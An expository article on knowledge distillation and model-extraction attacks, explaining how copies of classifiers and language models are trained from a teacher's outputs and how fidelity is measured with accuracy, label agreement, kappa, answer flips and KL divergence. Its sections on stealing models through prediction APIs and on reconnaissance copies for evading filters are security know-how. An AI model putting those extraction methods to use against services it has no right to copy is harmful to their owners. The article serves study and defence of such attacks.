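# Accuracy and KL divergence as measures of how closely a distilled copy matches its teacher

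## Distillation, model extraction and four ways a copy can match

Distillation trains one machine-learning model to reproduce the outputs of another. Developers use it to turn a large, expensive model into a small one that behaves much the same. Model extraction, also known as model stealing, is an unauthorised attempt to reproduce all or part of a model from its responses to queries. In both cases, the original model is the teacher, which security researchers also call the victim, target or oracle. The second model is the copy, also called the student in distillation.

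People usually judge a copy by its outputs. They measure how often it is right, how often it gives the same answer as the teacher, or how far its probabilities are from the teacher's (commonly with the KL divergence, an average log-ratio of the two sets of probabilities). What we can learn from these scores depends on what happens between a model's input and its output.

### Inside a network

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers in it. An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns one number for each class it can recognise. The calculation between them runs through a series of layers, each made up of neurons, or units. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. The usual function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which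 keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, if a neuron has incoming weights 2 and −1 and bias 1, inputs of 3 and 2 give 2×3 − 1×2 + 1 = 5, so it passes on 5. Inputs of 0 and 3 give −2, so it passes on 0.

The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. Engineers choose the architecture (how many layers, how many neurons in each), and training sets the parameters. A program starts with random values. It then computes the network's outputs on a batch of examples with known answers and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error, repeating these two steps many thousands of times.

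The raw numbers that come out of the last layer are the logits, one per class. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a network given a photograph of a car outputs the logits 10 for "car", 5 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.9933, 0.0067 and 0.000045, and the network's label is "car", the class with the highest probability. Logits of 110, 105 and 100 would give the same probabilities, because a constant added to every logit cancels out in the softmax formula.

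### Distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named distillation and gave it its standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. The most accurate system is often a very large network or an ensemble (several networks with averaged predictions), which costs too much to run for millions of users. A small network trained in the ordinary way on the same data does worse. Hinton and colleagues therefore trained the small network on the large one's probabilities, which they called soft targets.

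Soft targets contain more than labels do. A network that recognises a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but a far larger one than it gives to "carrot", and these ratios among the wrong answers reflect how the teacher generalises. The difficulty is that numbers like 0.0067 and 0.000045 hardly affect the training error. Hinton and colleagues solved this by dividing every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax:

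q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 5 the logits 10, 5 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the two smaller probabilities are now large enough to noticeably affect the distillation loss.

In practice a developer collects a transfer set of inputs, which may be the original training data or unlabelled material, and records the teacher's softened probabilities p for each. The student then trains at the same temperature to reduce the cross-entropy −Σ p_i log q_i, a quantity that reaches its minimum when the student's probabilities q equal p. After training, the temperature goes back to 1. If the correct labels are available, the developer adds a second term that rewards the right answer, at considerably lower weight. (The gradients from the soft targets shrink as 1/T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply that term by T² to keep the balance.)

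At a high temperature T, distillation approximately minimises the squared difference between the student's logits and the teacher's, provided both sets of logits average zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logit for class i is then approximately (z_i − v_i) / (N T²), where z_i is that logit, v_i is the teacher's logit for the same class, and N is the number of classes.

Hinton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their large network, with 1,200 units in each of two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after training with soft targets at temperature 20. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the transfer set, so the student never saw one in training. After they raised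 one number in the student, its bias for 3s, it classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly. It had learned about 3s from the teacher's probabilities on other digits.

Hinton and colleagues argued that identifying a model's knowledge with its parameter values had held researchers back, and proposed treating that knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. By that definition, a network with 800 units per layer can count as a successful student of one with 1,200, even though the two can't have the same weights. They reported success at the task, with 74 errors for the student and 67 for the teacher, but these totals don't show whether the two networks misclassified the same digits.

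### Extraction attacks

By 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others ran services that trained models for customers and answered prediction queries over the internet, sometimes for a fee per query. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that someone could use the answers to copy the models.

Their simplest attack needs no training at all. It works on logistic regression, a two-class model with no hidden layers, which returns the probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β))) for an input x. Rearranged, this is log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β. Every answer therefore supplies one linear equation in the unknown weights w and bias β, and for inputs with d features, d + 1 random queries are enough with high probability. A related attack on a digit classifier hosted by Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the result matched the original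 on every input Tramèr and colleagues tested. (They attacked models that they had trained in their own accounts, as stand-ins for a victim's.)

Attackers can rarely solve larger networks directly in this way, so they mostly train a copy instead. They gather inputs, send them to the service and train the copy on the pairs of inputs and answers. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and Pang, 2023) reports such attacks on commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Face++. Its default attack uses the loss −Σ f(x)·log g(x), where f(x) is the teacher's list of probabilities and g(x) is the copy's. This is Hinton's soft-target loss at temperature 1. *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (Zhang, Fang and Shi, 2021) even calls distillation a special case of extraction in which the person doing the copying has unusually good access.

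### Permission, data and answers

Distillation and model extraction can use the same training step, but extraction is by definition done without the permission of the teacher's owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, and uses the word "illicit" only for competitors who distil someone else's. Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Those figures and the attribution are the company's own, as is the later estimate in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new countermeasures have cut the data such campaigns collect by around 90 to 99%.

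Copying a model without authorisation is not necessarily illegal. In *Learning or Extraction?*, a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Tiwari (2026) finds that American copyright, trade-secret, contract and computer-fraud law each cover the practice only in part. Contract is the most direct tool, because major providers' terms of service forbid customers to train competing systems on outputs. But the terms bind the customer who accepted them, so a rival who buys the answers from a middleman may have broken no agreement. Two bills before Congress address only foreign actors. Whether a copy is authorised therefore often depends on a service agreement, and it has no bearing on how closely the copy matches its teacher.

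The training data also affects how closely a copy matches its teacher. A company that distils its own model can reuse the teacher's training data, while outsiders have to use what they can find. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and sorts the attackers' data into four kinds: data from the same distribution as the teacher's, data from the same subject area but a different distribution, unrelated data, and purely synthetic queries. A copy can learn a surprising amount even from unrelated queries. Zhang and colleagues sent images of handwritten digits to a classifier of clothing and obtained a copy that was right on 66.7% of clothing images, compared with 88% to 91% for their teachers on that task.

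A copy's high accuracy may come more from what the attacker already had than from the queries. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 queries drawn from the teacher's own dataset to copy a classifier of everyday objects that was right 78.4% of the time. A copy that started from publicly available weights, already trained on a large image collection, reached 78.1%. One with the same architecture but random starting weights reached 20.1%.

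Then there is the question of what the teacher returns. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish five levels of access. For the photograph of the car they look like this:

| Level of access | Answer to one query |
|---|---|
| Label | car |
| Label and score | car 0.9933 |
| Top-k scores (here k = 2) | car 0.9933, garbage truck 0.0067 |
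| All scores | car 0.9933, garbage truck 0.0067, carrot 0.000045 |
| Logits | car 10, garbage truck 5, carrot 0 |

The last two levels are similar because the logarithm of each score equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for all classes. An attacker who receives every score at full precision can therefore undo the softmax, choose any temperature and carry out Hinton's procedure as written. Rounding can prevent this. The carrot's score, for example, is 0.000 to three decimal places, so its logit can't be recovered. At the other end of the table, an attacker receives only labels and no soft targets. Using only labels, Tramèr and colleagues still matched their targets on more than 99% of the input space for several kinds of model, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries as with scores.

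Some forms of distillation use the teacher's internal activations, but Hinton's needs only its outputs. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore overstates the difference when it contrasts extraction, which works only from inputs and outputs, with traditional distillation, which it describes as requiring direct access to the teacher's parameters. Oliynyk and colleagues more accurately say that full access to the teacher and its training data is a common assumption in distillation research, and that methods relying only on the teacher's responses carry over to attacks.

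Chatbots fit the table less neatly because they return text. A language model produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), but users normally see only the token the system picked, so most are near the label-only level. Some of the text may also stay hidden. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, users normally see final responses, summaries of reasoning and interactions with tools. The company withholds the full reasoning, which is especially valuable as training data because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out.

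### Four goals, from strongest to weakest

"Copying a model" can mean several things, which Jagielski and colleagues put in order. In this section, f is the teacher and g is the copy.

**Exact extraction** asks for the same architecture and identical values for every parameter. If θ stands for the full list of weights and biases, the condition is

θ_g = θ_f

**Functionally equivalent extraction** drops the weights and asks for identical outputs:

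g(x) = f(x) for every x in X

Here X is the set of all possible inputs. For an image classifier, it includes every pattern of pixels, almost all of which are noise that no user would send. A looser version, (ε, δ)-functional equivalence, allows small differences in output and a small share of exceptions.

**Fidelity extraction** asks for a match on a particular population of inputs, D_F, under a particular measure of similarity, S. The attacker tries to maximise

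Pr[ S(g(x), f(x)) ], with x drawn from D_F

Jagielski and colleagues use label agreement, for which S holds when g and f give the same top label. Other choices include measures of how close the two sets of probabilities are. The population of inputs matters as much as the measure. For this reason, Tramèr and colleagues had already used two error rates, one over test data that resembled the training data and one over points scattered uniformly across the input space. A copy can do well on the first and badly on the second, so a fidelity figure means little unless the reader knows which inputs were used.

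**Task accuracy extraction** leaves the teacher out of the formula altogether. With D_A as the true distribution of inputs x and their correct labels y, the attacker tries to maximise

Pr[ argmax g(x) = y ], with (x, y) drawn from D_A

where argmax g(x) is the copy's top label. This is the easiest of the four goals, because the copy has no need to reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

A copy that meets one of the first three goals also meets the ones below it, though its accuracy is only guaranteed to equal the teacher's. An exact copy gives the same outputs as the teacher on every input, so it is functionally equivalent. A functionally equivalent copy has perfect fidelity on any population of inputs and under any reasonable measure of similarity. A copy with perfect label agreement on the task's own inputs has exactly the teacher's accuracy there. Without further argument, meeting a lower goal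 does not show that a copy meets a higher one.

Attackers want different things from a copy, depending on their motive. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) separates theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants to stop paying for the service, or to sell a rival one, and so cares about accuracy. A copy that is more accurate than the original serves the thief even better.

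Reconnaissance is preparation for a further attack on the teacher, so the copy needs to reproduce the teacher's peculiarities. Someone who wants to get spam past a filter can search the copy for messages it lets through and then try them on the real filter, which works only if both make the same mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues note that this attacker needs fidelity on slightly altered inputs more than on ordinary ones. A different attacker may want to find out whether a certain person's record was in the training data. The model's confidence about that record is often the clue, so the copy has to match the teacher's confidence on ordinary data, including outliers. Functional equivalence would serve any of these purposes, and would also let the attacker study the copy's internal activations for traits of the input that the model was never meant to detect. *AI Security in the Foundation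 Model Era* (2026) lists further attacks, including the recovery of private data, as one of the main uses of an extracted model.

### A copy that corrects its teacher

Accuracy and fidelity can conflict. Jagielski and Papernot illustrate this with points of two classes on a plane and a teacher that classifies them with a straight line, which puts four points on the wrong side. Suppose there are 20 points, so the teacher's accuracy is 80%.

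One copy's line differs slightly from the teacher's but leaves all 20 points on the same side. It makes the same four mistakes as the teacher, so its accuracy is 80% and its label agreement is 100%. A second copy's line classifies every point correctly. Its accuracy is 100%, but its label agreement is only 80% because it differs from the teacher on the four points the teacher got wrong. The thief should prefer the second copy. The attacker on reconnaissance should prefer the first, because it reproduces the teacher's mistakes, which are what that attacker needs to find.

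In general, a copy that is always right agrees with the teacher only when the teacher is right, so its label agreement equals the teacher's accuracy. The correct-label term in Hinton's procedure also pushes a student away from the teacher wherever the teacher is wrong. Hinton and colleagues recommended this term because a small student cannot match the soft targets exactly, and erring towards the right answer helps. The term is useful to anyone distilling a model to obtain a good product, but anyone who wants a faithful record of the teacher's behaviour should leave it out.

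Liang and colleagues copied Amazon's commercial classifier of facial expressions using several photo datasets, and the dataset that gave the highest fidelity also gave the lowest accuracy. Either score alone would have misled a reader about the other, though some of the gap between them may come from the labels, since Amazon's service used eight categories of emotion and the datasets used seven.

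### Why outputs cannot single out the weights

Exact extraction comes first in the list only as a limiting case. Jagielski and colleagues call it a strawman because, for ReLU networks, no number of queries can guarantee it. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs, so an attacker who sees only outputs cannot tell them apart.

The simplest case is reordering the neurons in a hidden layer. If two neurons swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, each neuron in the next layer still receives the same sum. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, all of which produce the same output.

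Someone could also add a neuron with incoming weights of 0 and a bias of −1. Its total is −1 for every input, and ReLU turns that into 0, so the neuron contributes nothing whatever its outgoing weight is. No query could reveal that weight, or even that the neuron exists.

We can check the third change on the neuron from earlier, which has incoming weights 2 and −1 and bias 1. Suppose it feeds an output with an outgoing weight of 3 and an output bias of 0.5. For the inputs 3 and 2, the neuron passes on 5, and the output is 3×5 + 0.5 = 15.5. If we multiply the incoming weights and the neuron's bias by c = 4, they become 8, −4 and 4, and if we divide the outgoing weight by 4, it becomes 0.75. The neuron's total is then 8×3 − 4×2 + 4 = 20, and the output is still 0.75×20 + 0.5 = 15.5. For the inputs 0 and 3, the neuron's total changes from −2 to −8, but ReLU turns both into 0, so the output is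 0.5 either way.

This works for every input because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) whenever c is positive, and the smaller outgoing weight cancels the factor c. A negative c would fail because it would switch the neuron on where it had been off. Only the outgoing weights should be scaled down, and the output bias should stay the same. Jagielski and colleagues write that the output "weights and biases" are both scaled down, but dividing the bias of 0.5 by 4 as well would give 15.125 and change the function.

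Every hidden neuron can have its own value of c, so infinitely many networks have identical outputs but different internal values. In the example, the hidden neuron passes on 5 in one network and 20 in the other. From outputs alone, an attacker can learn at most which family of equivalent networks the teacher belongs to. Some attackers also measure the power consumption or timing of the hardware that runs the model, which can reveal more. Logistic regression doesn't have this ambiguity because it has no hidden neurons to reorder or rescale, so Tramèr and colleagues could recover its actual coefficients.

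Even functional equivalence is a claim about every possible input, and an evaluator can only test some of them. The figures reported for a copy therefore nearly always measure the two weaker goals, as accuracy, agreement or divergence on a particular set of inputs. It is still unclear how much we can infer from a given score about the stronger goals, which are to match the teacher's behaviour on untested inputs and the activations and weights that produce it.

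## Matching accuracy and matching labels

The quickest way to compare a copy with its teacher is to score both on the same labelled test set. If the teacher is right on a share a of the inputs and the copy on a share b, the accuracy gap is |a − b|. A gap near zero means the two models are right about equally often, though not necessarily on the same inputs.

Label agreement compares the models input by input, and it doesn't require correct labels. An evaluator runs both models on n inputs and computes the share on which they give the same top label:

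agreement = (1/n) Σ 1[ argmax f(x_i) = argmax g(x_i) ]

Here f is the teacher, g is the copy, and 1[...] equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula to measure the fidelity of distilled students. The formula leaves out confidence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that assign probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 to the first of two classes. These models disagree on the label although their probabilities are almost equal, while models with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.51 agree.

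### What the accuracies allow

Every test input belongs to one of four groups: both models are right, only the teacher is right, only the copy is right, or both are wrong. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), a study of compressed language models, arranges the groups in a two-by-two table. With p11, p10, p01 and p00 as their shares, in that order, the accuracies are

a = p11 + p10 and b = p11 + p01

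and so

a − b = p10 − p01

The gap is therefore zero whenever the copy corrects as many of the teacher's mistakes as it adds. For example, two models with 50% accuracy could each be right on exactly the half of the test that the other gets wrong, so their accuracy gap would be zero even though they would never give the same label.

The accuracies do limit how much two models can agree. The teacher is wrong on a share 1 − a of the inputs and the copy on a share 1 − b, so at most 2 − a − b of the inputs involve a mistake by either. On the rest, at least a + b − 1, both are right and therefore agree. For the upper limit, the two models must disagree wherever exactly one of them is right, and the more accurate model has at least |a − b| more correct answers than the other. Together:

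a + b − 1 ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |a − b|

(When a + b is less than 1, the lower limit is negative and tells us nothing, except in two-class tasks, where two wrong answers are always the same answer and the minimum is |a + b − 1|.)

Stanton and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three independently trained models that reach 55%, 75% and 95% accuracy. The 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 1 − 0.40 = 60% of inputs, while the 75% and 95% models must agree on at least 0.75 + 0.95 − 1 = 70%. The 75% model must therefore match the 95% model more often than the 55% model does, even though neither learned anything from it. To address this, they also distill a student from an unrelated teacher for comparison.

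When two models are both very accurate, their agreement can only fall within a narrow range. Two classifiers that are each right 99% of the time must agree on at least 98% of inputs, so a reported agreement of 98% would be the lowest possible.

### Two classifiers with 90% accuracy

Suppose a teacher and a copy each sort 1,000 inputs into two classes, and each classifies 900 correctly. The table shows four ways their answers could overlap.

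| | Lowest agreement | Independent errors | 93% agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 800 | 810 | 865 | 900 |
| Only the teacher right | 100 | 90 | 35 | 0 |
| Only the copy right | 100 | 90 | 35 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 10 | 65 | 100 |
| Label agreement | 80% | 82% | 93% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.11 | 0 | 0.61 | 1 |

The accuracy gap is zero in every column. Errors are independent when a mistake by one model doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Both models are then right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of inputs and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%.

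An agreement of 93% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, since two unrelated classifiers of this quality would reach 82%. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the greatest amount that was possible:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), with c_exp = a·b + (1 − a)(1 − b)

where c_obs is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from independent errors. In the example, κ = (0.93 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11 / 0.18, or about 0.61. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced this use of kappa to compare image classifiers with people, and called it error consistency.

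Researchers also compute kappa from the labels themselves, which can give quite a different result. The expected agreement then depends on how often each model uses each label. If both models in the example put half of the inputs in each class, the expected agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.93 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.86. Goel and colleagues point out that this version doesn't adjust for accuracy. The two unrelated classifiers, which agree on 82% of inputs, would have a kappa of 0.64 instead of 0. A reported kappa is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the formula for expected agreement.

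### Why shared errors are better evidence

In the 93% column, the copy is right on 865 (96%) of the 900 inputs that the teacher gets right, and it repeats 65 of the teacher's 100 errors. An unrelated classifier with the same accuracy would be right on 810 (90%) of those 900 inputs and would repeat 10 of the errors. Both of the copy's counts are 55 above chance, which is an increase of about 7% for the correct answers and 550% for the repeated errors.

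Two models can agree on correct answers without one copying the other, because training for the task pushes any model towards those answers. There is no such general reason for two models to make the same mistake. Geirhos and colleagues therefore say that the few errors of accurate decision makers are the most informative trials, and that inputs on which two decision makers both succeed provide little evidence about how either one works.

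Geirhos and colleagues tested mostly on difficult images because people and networks were both right about 96% of the time on ordinary photographs, which leaves few errors to compare. They used line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. On the shape-and-texture pictures, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. A test of how closely a copy matches its teacher should likewise include plenty of inputs that the teacher gets wrong.

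Kappa is also unstable when both models are very accurate, because 1 − c_exp is then close to zero. If both models are right on 990 of 1,000 inputs, one more shared error raises kappa by about 0.10, compared with about 0.01 in the 90% example.

A high kappa still does not prove that one model is a copy of another. The highest kappa that Geirhos and colleagues observed was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, well above the 0.61 in the example. These networks have different architectures, with 121 and 18 layers, and neither is a distilled copy of the other. Both had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Similar errors also do not prove that two models work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, and give the comparison of two sorting algorithms that always produce the same list by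 different steps.

Error consistency has a further problem when a task has more than two possible answers. It only records whether each answer was right or wrong, so two models that miss exactly the same questions score a perfect 1 even if they never choose the same wrong option. Goel and colleagues fix this with a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). It can use the models' full probabilities, but it also works with labels alone. If every question has m options, the expected agreement is then

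c_exp = a·b + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (m − 1)

and c_obs is ordinary label agreement. For two models with 90% accuracy on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3 = 0.813, and an observed 93% gives a score of 0.625. With two options, the formula is the same as for error consistency.

Dividing by m − 1 assumes that unrelated models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options, which real language models don't do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that both models of a pair got wrong. On one set of tests, each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have matched a third of the time. The real models matched substantially more often, especially the accurate ones. Two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, chose the same wrong option 97% of the time, but some pairs with no obvious connection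 also matched unexpectedly often.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because one wrong option was especially tempting. Shared errors can therefore come from the questions as well as from a common origin.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a better baseline. Its measure excludes questions that both models answer correctly and gives the share of the remaining questions on which they choose the same wrong answer. In the 90% example, at least one model is wrong on 135 inputs and both are wrong on 65, so the rate is 48%, compared with 5% for independent errors. The baseline is how often other models' wrong answers coincide on each question. A wrong answer that many models choose raises both the baseline and the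 score, so it isn't mistaken for a special connection between the two models. For a suspected copy, only the excess over such a baseline is evidence that it learned from this particular teacher.

### Equal accuracy and changed answers

Compressed language models provide direct evidence that a copy can match its teacher's accuracy even when many of its answers differ from the teacher's. Developers quantise a model by storing its weights or activations with fewer bits, for instance 8 or 4 instead of 16, to make it cheaper to run. They make the compressed copy from the teacher's own weights and usually want it to be a drop-in replacement.

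In the main experiments of *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied five chat models from the Llama2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion parameters. They compared each 16-bit original with versions from up to six quantisation schemes on seven benchmarks. Besides accuracy, they counted flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Accuracy mostly stayed within one percentage point of the original, and the largest drops were about two or three points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

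In several of their tests, the accuracy gap was exactly zero to the precision reported:

| Compressed model | Test | Accuracy before and after | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13b chat, 8-bit weights (GPTQ) | PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 79.16% | 0.21% |
| Yi-6b chat, 8-bit (Bitsandbytes) | MMLU, exam questions | 62.95% | 3.62% |
| Llama2-7b chat, 4-bit (Bitsandbytes) | PIQA | 77.20% | 6.09% |
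| Cohere R-plus, 8-bit (Bitsandbytes) | GSM8K, mathematical word problems | 69.52% | 12.43% |

By accuracy alone, all four copies are perfect. Yet the last one had about 60 times as many flips as the first.

Flips also leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Dutta and colleagues excluded these partly because exact matches are rare when a model writes out its answer, and partly because users may care less about them. For the Yi model on MMLU, including them raises the share of changed answers from 3.62% to 5.20%, so label agreement is 94.8%. A study of fidelity should count these changes because shared wrong answers are its most useful evidence.

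PIQA questions have only two options, so every changed answer is a flip. The 4-bit Llama2-7b model agreed with its original on 93.9% of the questions, and both models were 77.2% accurate, which gives a kappa of 0.83. This is only slightly higher than the 0.793 for the two separately trained image classifiers, although the tests are too different for a close comparison.

Compression corrects almost as many answers as it spoils, and most changes happen on questions where the model was already uncertain. Dutta and colleagues measured the difference between a model's probabilities for its best and second-best options, which they call the top margin. For Llama2-70b chat on MMLU, it averaged 0.758 when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. A small change in the probabilities can more easily reverse a narrow margin, so wrong answers change more often.

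Out of every 1,000 questions, the original model answered about 632 correctly and 368 incorrectly. Compressing it to 4 bits with Bitsandbytes changed 5.0% of the right answers (about 32) and 13.2% of the wrong ones (about 49). About 24 of those 49 became correct, more than the one in three expected from random changes, because the other options were not equally likely. With 32 correct answers lost and 24 gained, accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, even though about 81 answers had changed.

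It is less clear whether flips matter to users. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade longer conversations from the MT-Bench benchmark. The average score of Llama2-70b chat fell from 7.43 to 7.06 in its 8-bit Bitsandbytes version and 7.02 in the 4-bit one, while accuracy on MMLU stayed within one point of the original. Some of the smaller compressed models scored slightly better than their originals, which they attribute to noise in the grading. They describe flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, which may not make the results visibly worse.

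*The Illusion of Equivalency* proves that overall accuracy can't guarantee stable individual answers, and proposes a measure called correctness agreement, the share of questions that both models get right. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) summarises a study that applied such a measure to models compressed to between 8 and 2 bits. The study found that behaviour diverged at moderate compression even when accuracy looked unchanged. Correctness agreement suits a developer who wants to keep a model's correct answers, but it is less useful for detecting a copy because it leaves out the errors that both models make.

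Conversely, two copies can change a similar number of decisions but differ widely in accuracy, because the changes can help or harm. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models. She defined a flip as a change in the model's most likely next token, so her rates aren't comparable with those of Dutta and colleagues. Two copies of Gemma-3-4B had nearly the same flip rate on GSM8K, but one lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy while the other gained 4.8.

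Some disagreement between a copy and its teacher comes from how the models are run rather than from copying or compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland, who found that a model's answers can flip when an engineer changes the software that runs it, restarts it or groups the inputs differently. They therefore count only the flips beyond this background level. An evaluator should likewise run the teacher twice under realistic conditions before treating agreement slightly below 100% as a defect of the copy.

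### When accuracy is the right measure

When a competitor wants a working product, like the thief in Jagielski and colleagues' account, the harm should be measured by the copy's own accuracy on the work the competitor wants it to do. Label agreement counts copied mistakes as successes, though the competitor has no use for them. The accuracy gap doesn't show whether the copy is better or worse than the teacher. If the teacher has 90% accuracy, the gap is five points both for a copy with 95% accuracy and for one with 85%. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the real task closely resembles the benchmark. They are more doubtful about open-ended writing, since a multiple-choice score may be a poor guide to the quality of longer text.

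Some of the copy's accuracy may also come from sources other than the teacher, such as the publicly available weights that Zhang and colleagues' copy started from. To estimate what a competitor gained by copying, an evaluator has to subtract from the copy's accuracy the accuracy that the competitor could have reached with the same data and starting weights without the teacher's answers.

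## KL divergence between teacher and copy

Label agreement reduces each output to a single label. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities behind it. If the teacher gives class i the probability p_i for some input and the copy gives it q_i, the divergence for that input is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

Each term is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, multiplied by the teacher's probability. Suppose a teacher gives two classes the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, while a copy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The terms are 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) = 0.2301 and 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4) = −0.1386, so the divergence is 0.0915. Single terms can be negative, but the sum never is, and it equals zero only if the copy's probabilities are the same as the teacher's. (In a passing remark, Stanton and colleagues print the formula with the ratio upside down, which would give the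 opposite sign.)

KL divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms and in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. All figures below are in nats. If labels are drawn at random according to the teacher's probabilities, the teacher's probability for the drawn label is, on a geometric average, e^KL times the copy's. This factor is 1.10 at 0.0915 nats and 2.72 at 1 nat.

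For a test set, evaluators usually report the mean over its n inputs:

mean KL = (1/n) Σ KL( f(x_k) ‖ g(x_k) )

Stanton and colleagues report KL divergence alongside label agreement. In one experiment, they distilled a small image classifier into a student of the same architecture, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On test images, the mean KL was 0.836 nats and the agreement was 77.2%. The factor e^0.836 is about 2.3, so the student's predictions differ substantially from its teacher's, although a copy that gave every class a probability of 1% could score as much as 4.6 nats.

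The loss in Hinton's procedure, the cross-entropy −Σ p_i log q_i, differs from the KL divergence only by a quantity that the copy can't influence:

KL(p‖q) = −Σ p_i log q_i − H(p), with H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i

H(p) is the entropy of the teacher's output, which measures the teacher's uncertainty. It stays fixed while the copy trains, so cross-entropy and KL divergence have the same gradients and reach their minimum at the same point. In the example above, the cross-entropy is 0.592 and the entropy is 0.500, so the KL divergence is 0.092. A perfect copy would have a KL divergence of 0 but a cross-entropy of 0.500, which makes KL divergence easier to read as a score. If the teacher returns only a label, an attacker has to assign that label a probability of 1. The entropy is then zero, and the KL divergence becomes −log of the copy's probability for that label.

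### The two directions

KL divergence isn't symmetric. If p is the teacher's distribution and q is the copy's, KL(p‖q) is the forward direction and KL(q‖p) is the reverse. The forward direction weights each log-ratio by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the copy gives little probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher. The reverse direction weights by the copy's probability, so it is large when the copy puts probability on outputs that are unlikely under the teacher.

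Take a teacher that can't decide between two labels and all but rules out another, with probabilities 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. One copy commits to a single label, and another hedges across all three:

| Copy's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The hedging copy is much closer to the teacher by forward KL, but the committed copy is slightly closer by reverse KL because it puts almost no probability on the label that the teacher rejects. Since the order of the models can change the ranking, "the KL divergence" is ambiguous unless a paper states which model comes first.

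The choice between forward and reverse divergence often depends on what data are available. Diffusion models, for example, generate images by removing noise from random pixels, and developers distil them to reduce the number of steps. According to *Data-free Multistep Diffusion Distillation* (2026), distillation without training data typically minimises the reverse divergence, while distillation with data minimises the forward one. The reverse divergence suits the first case because it averages over the student's own output, which the developer can always generate. From here on, "KL divergence" means the forward direction, which is standard for classifiers.

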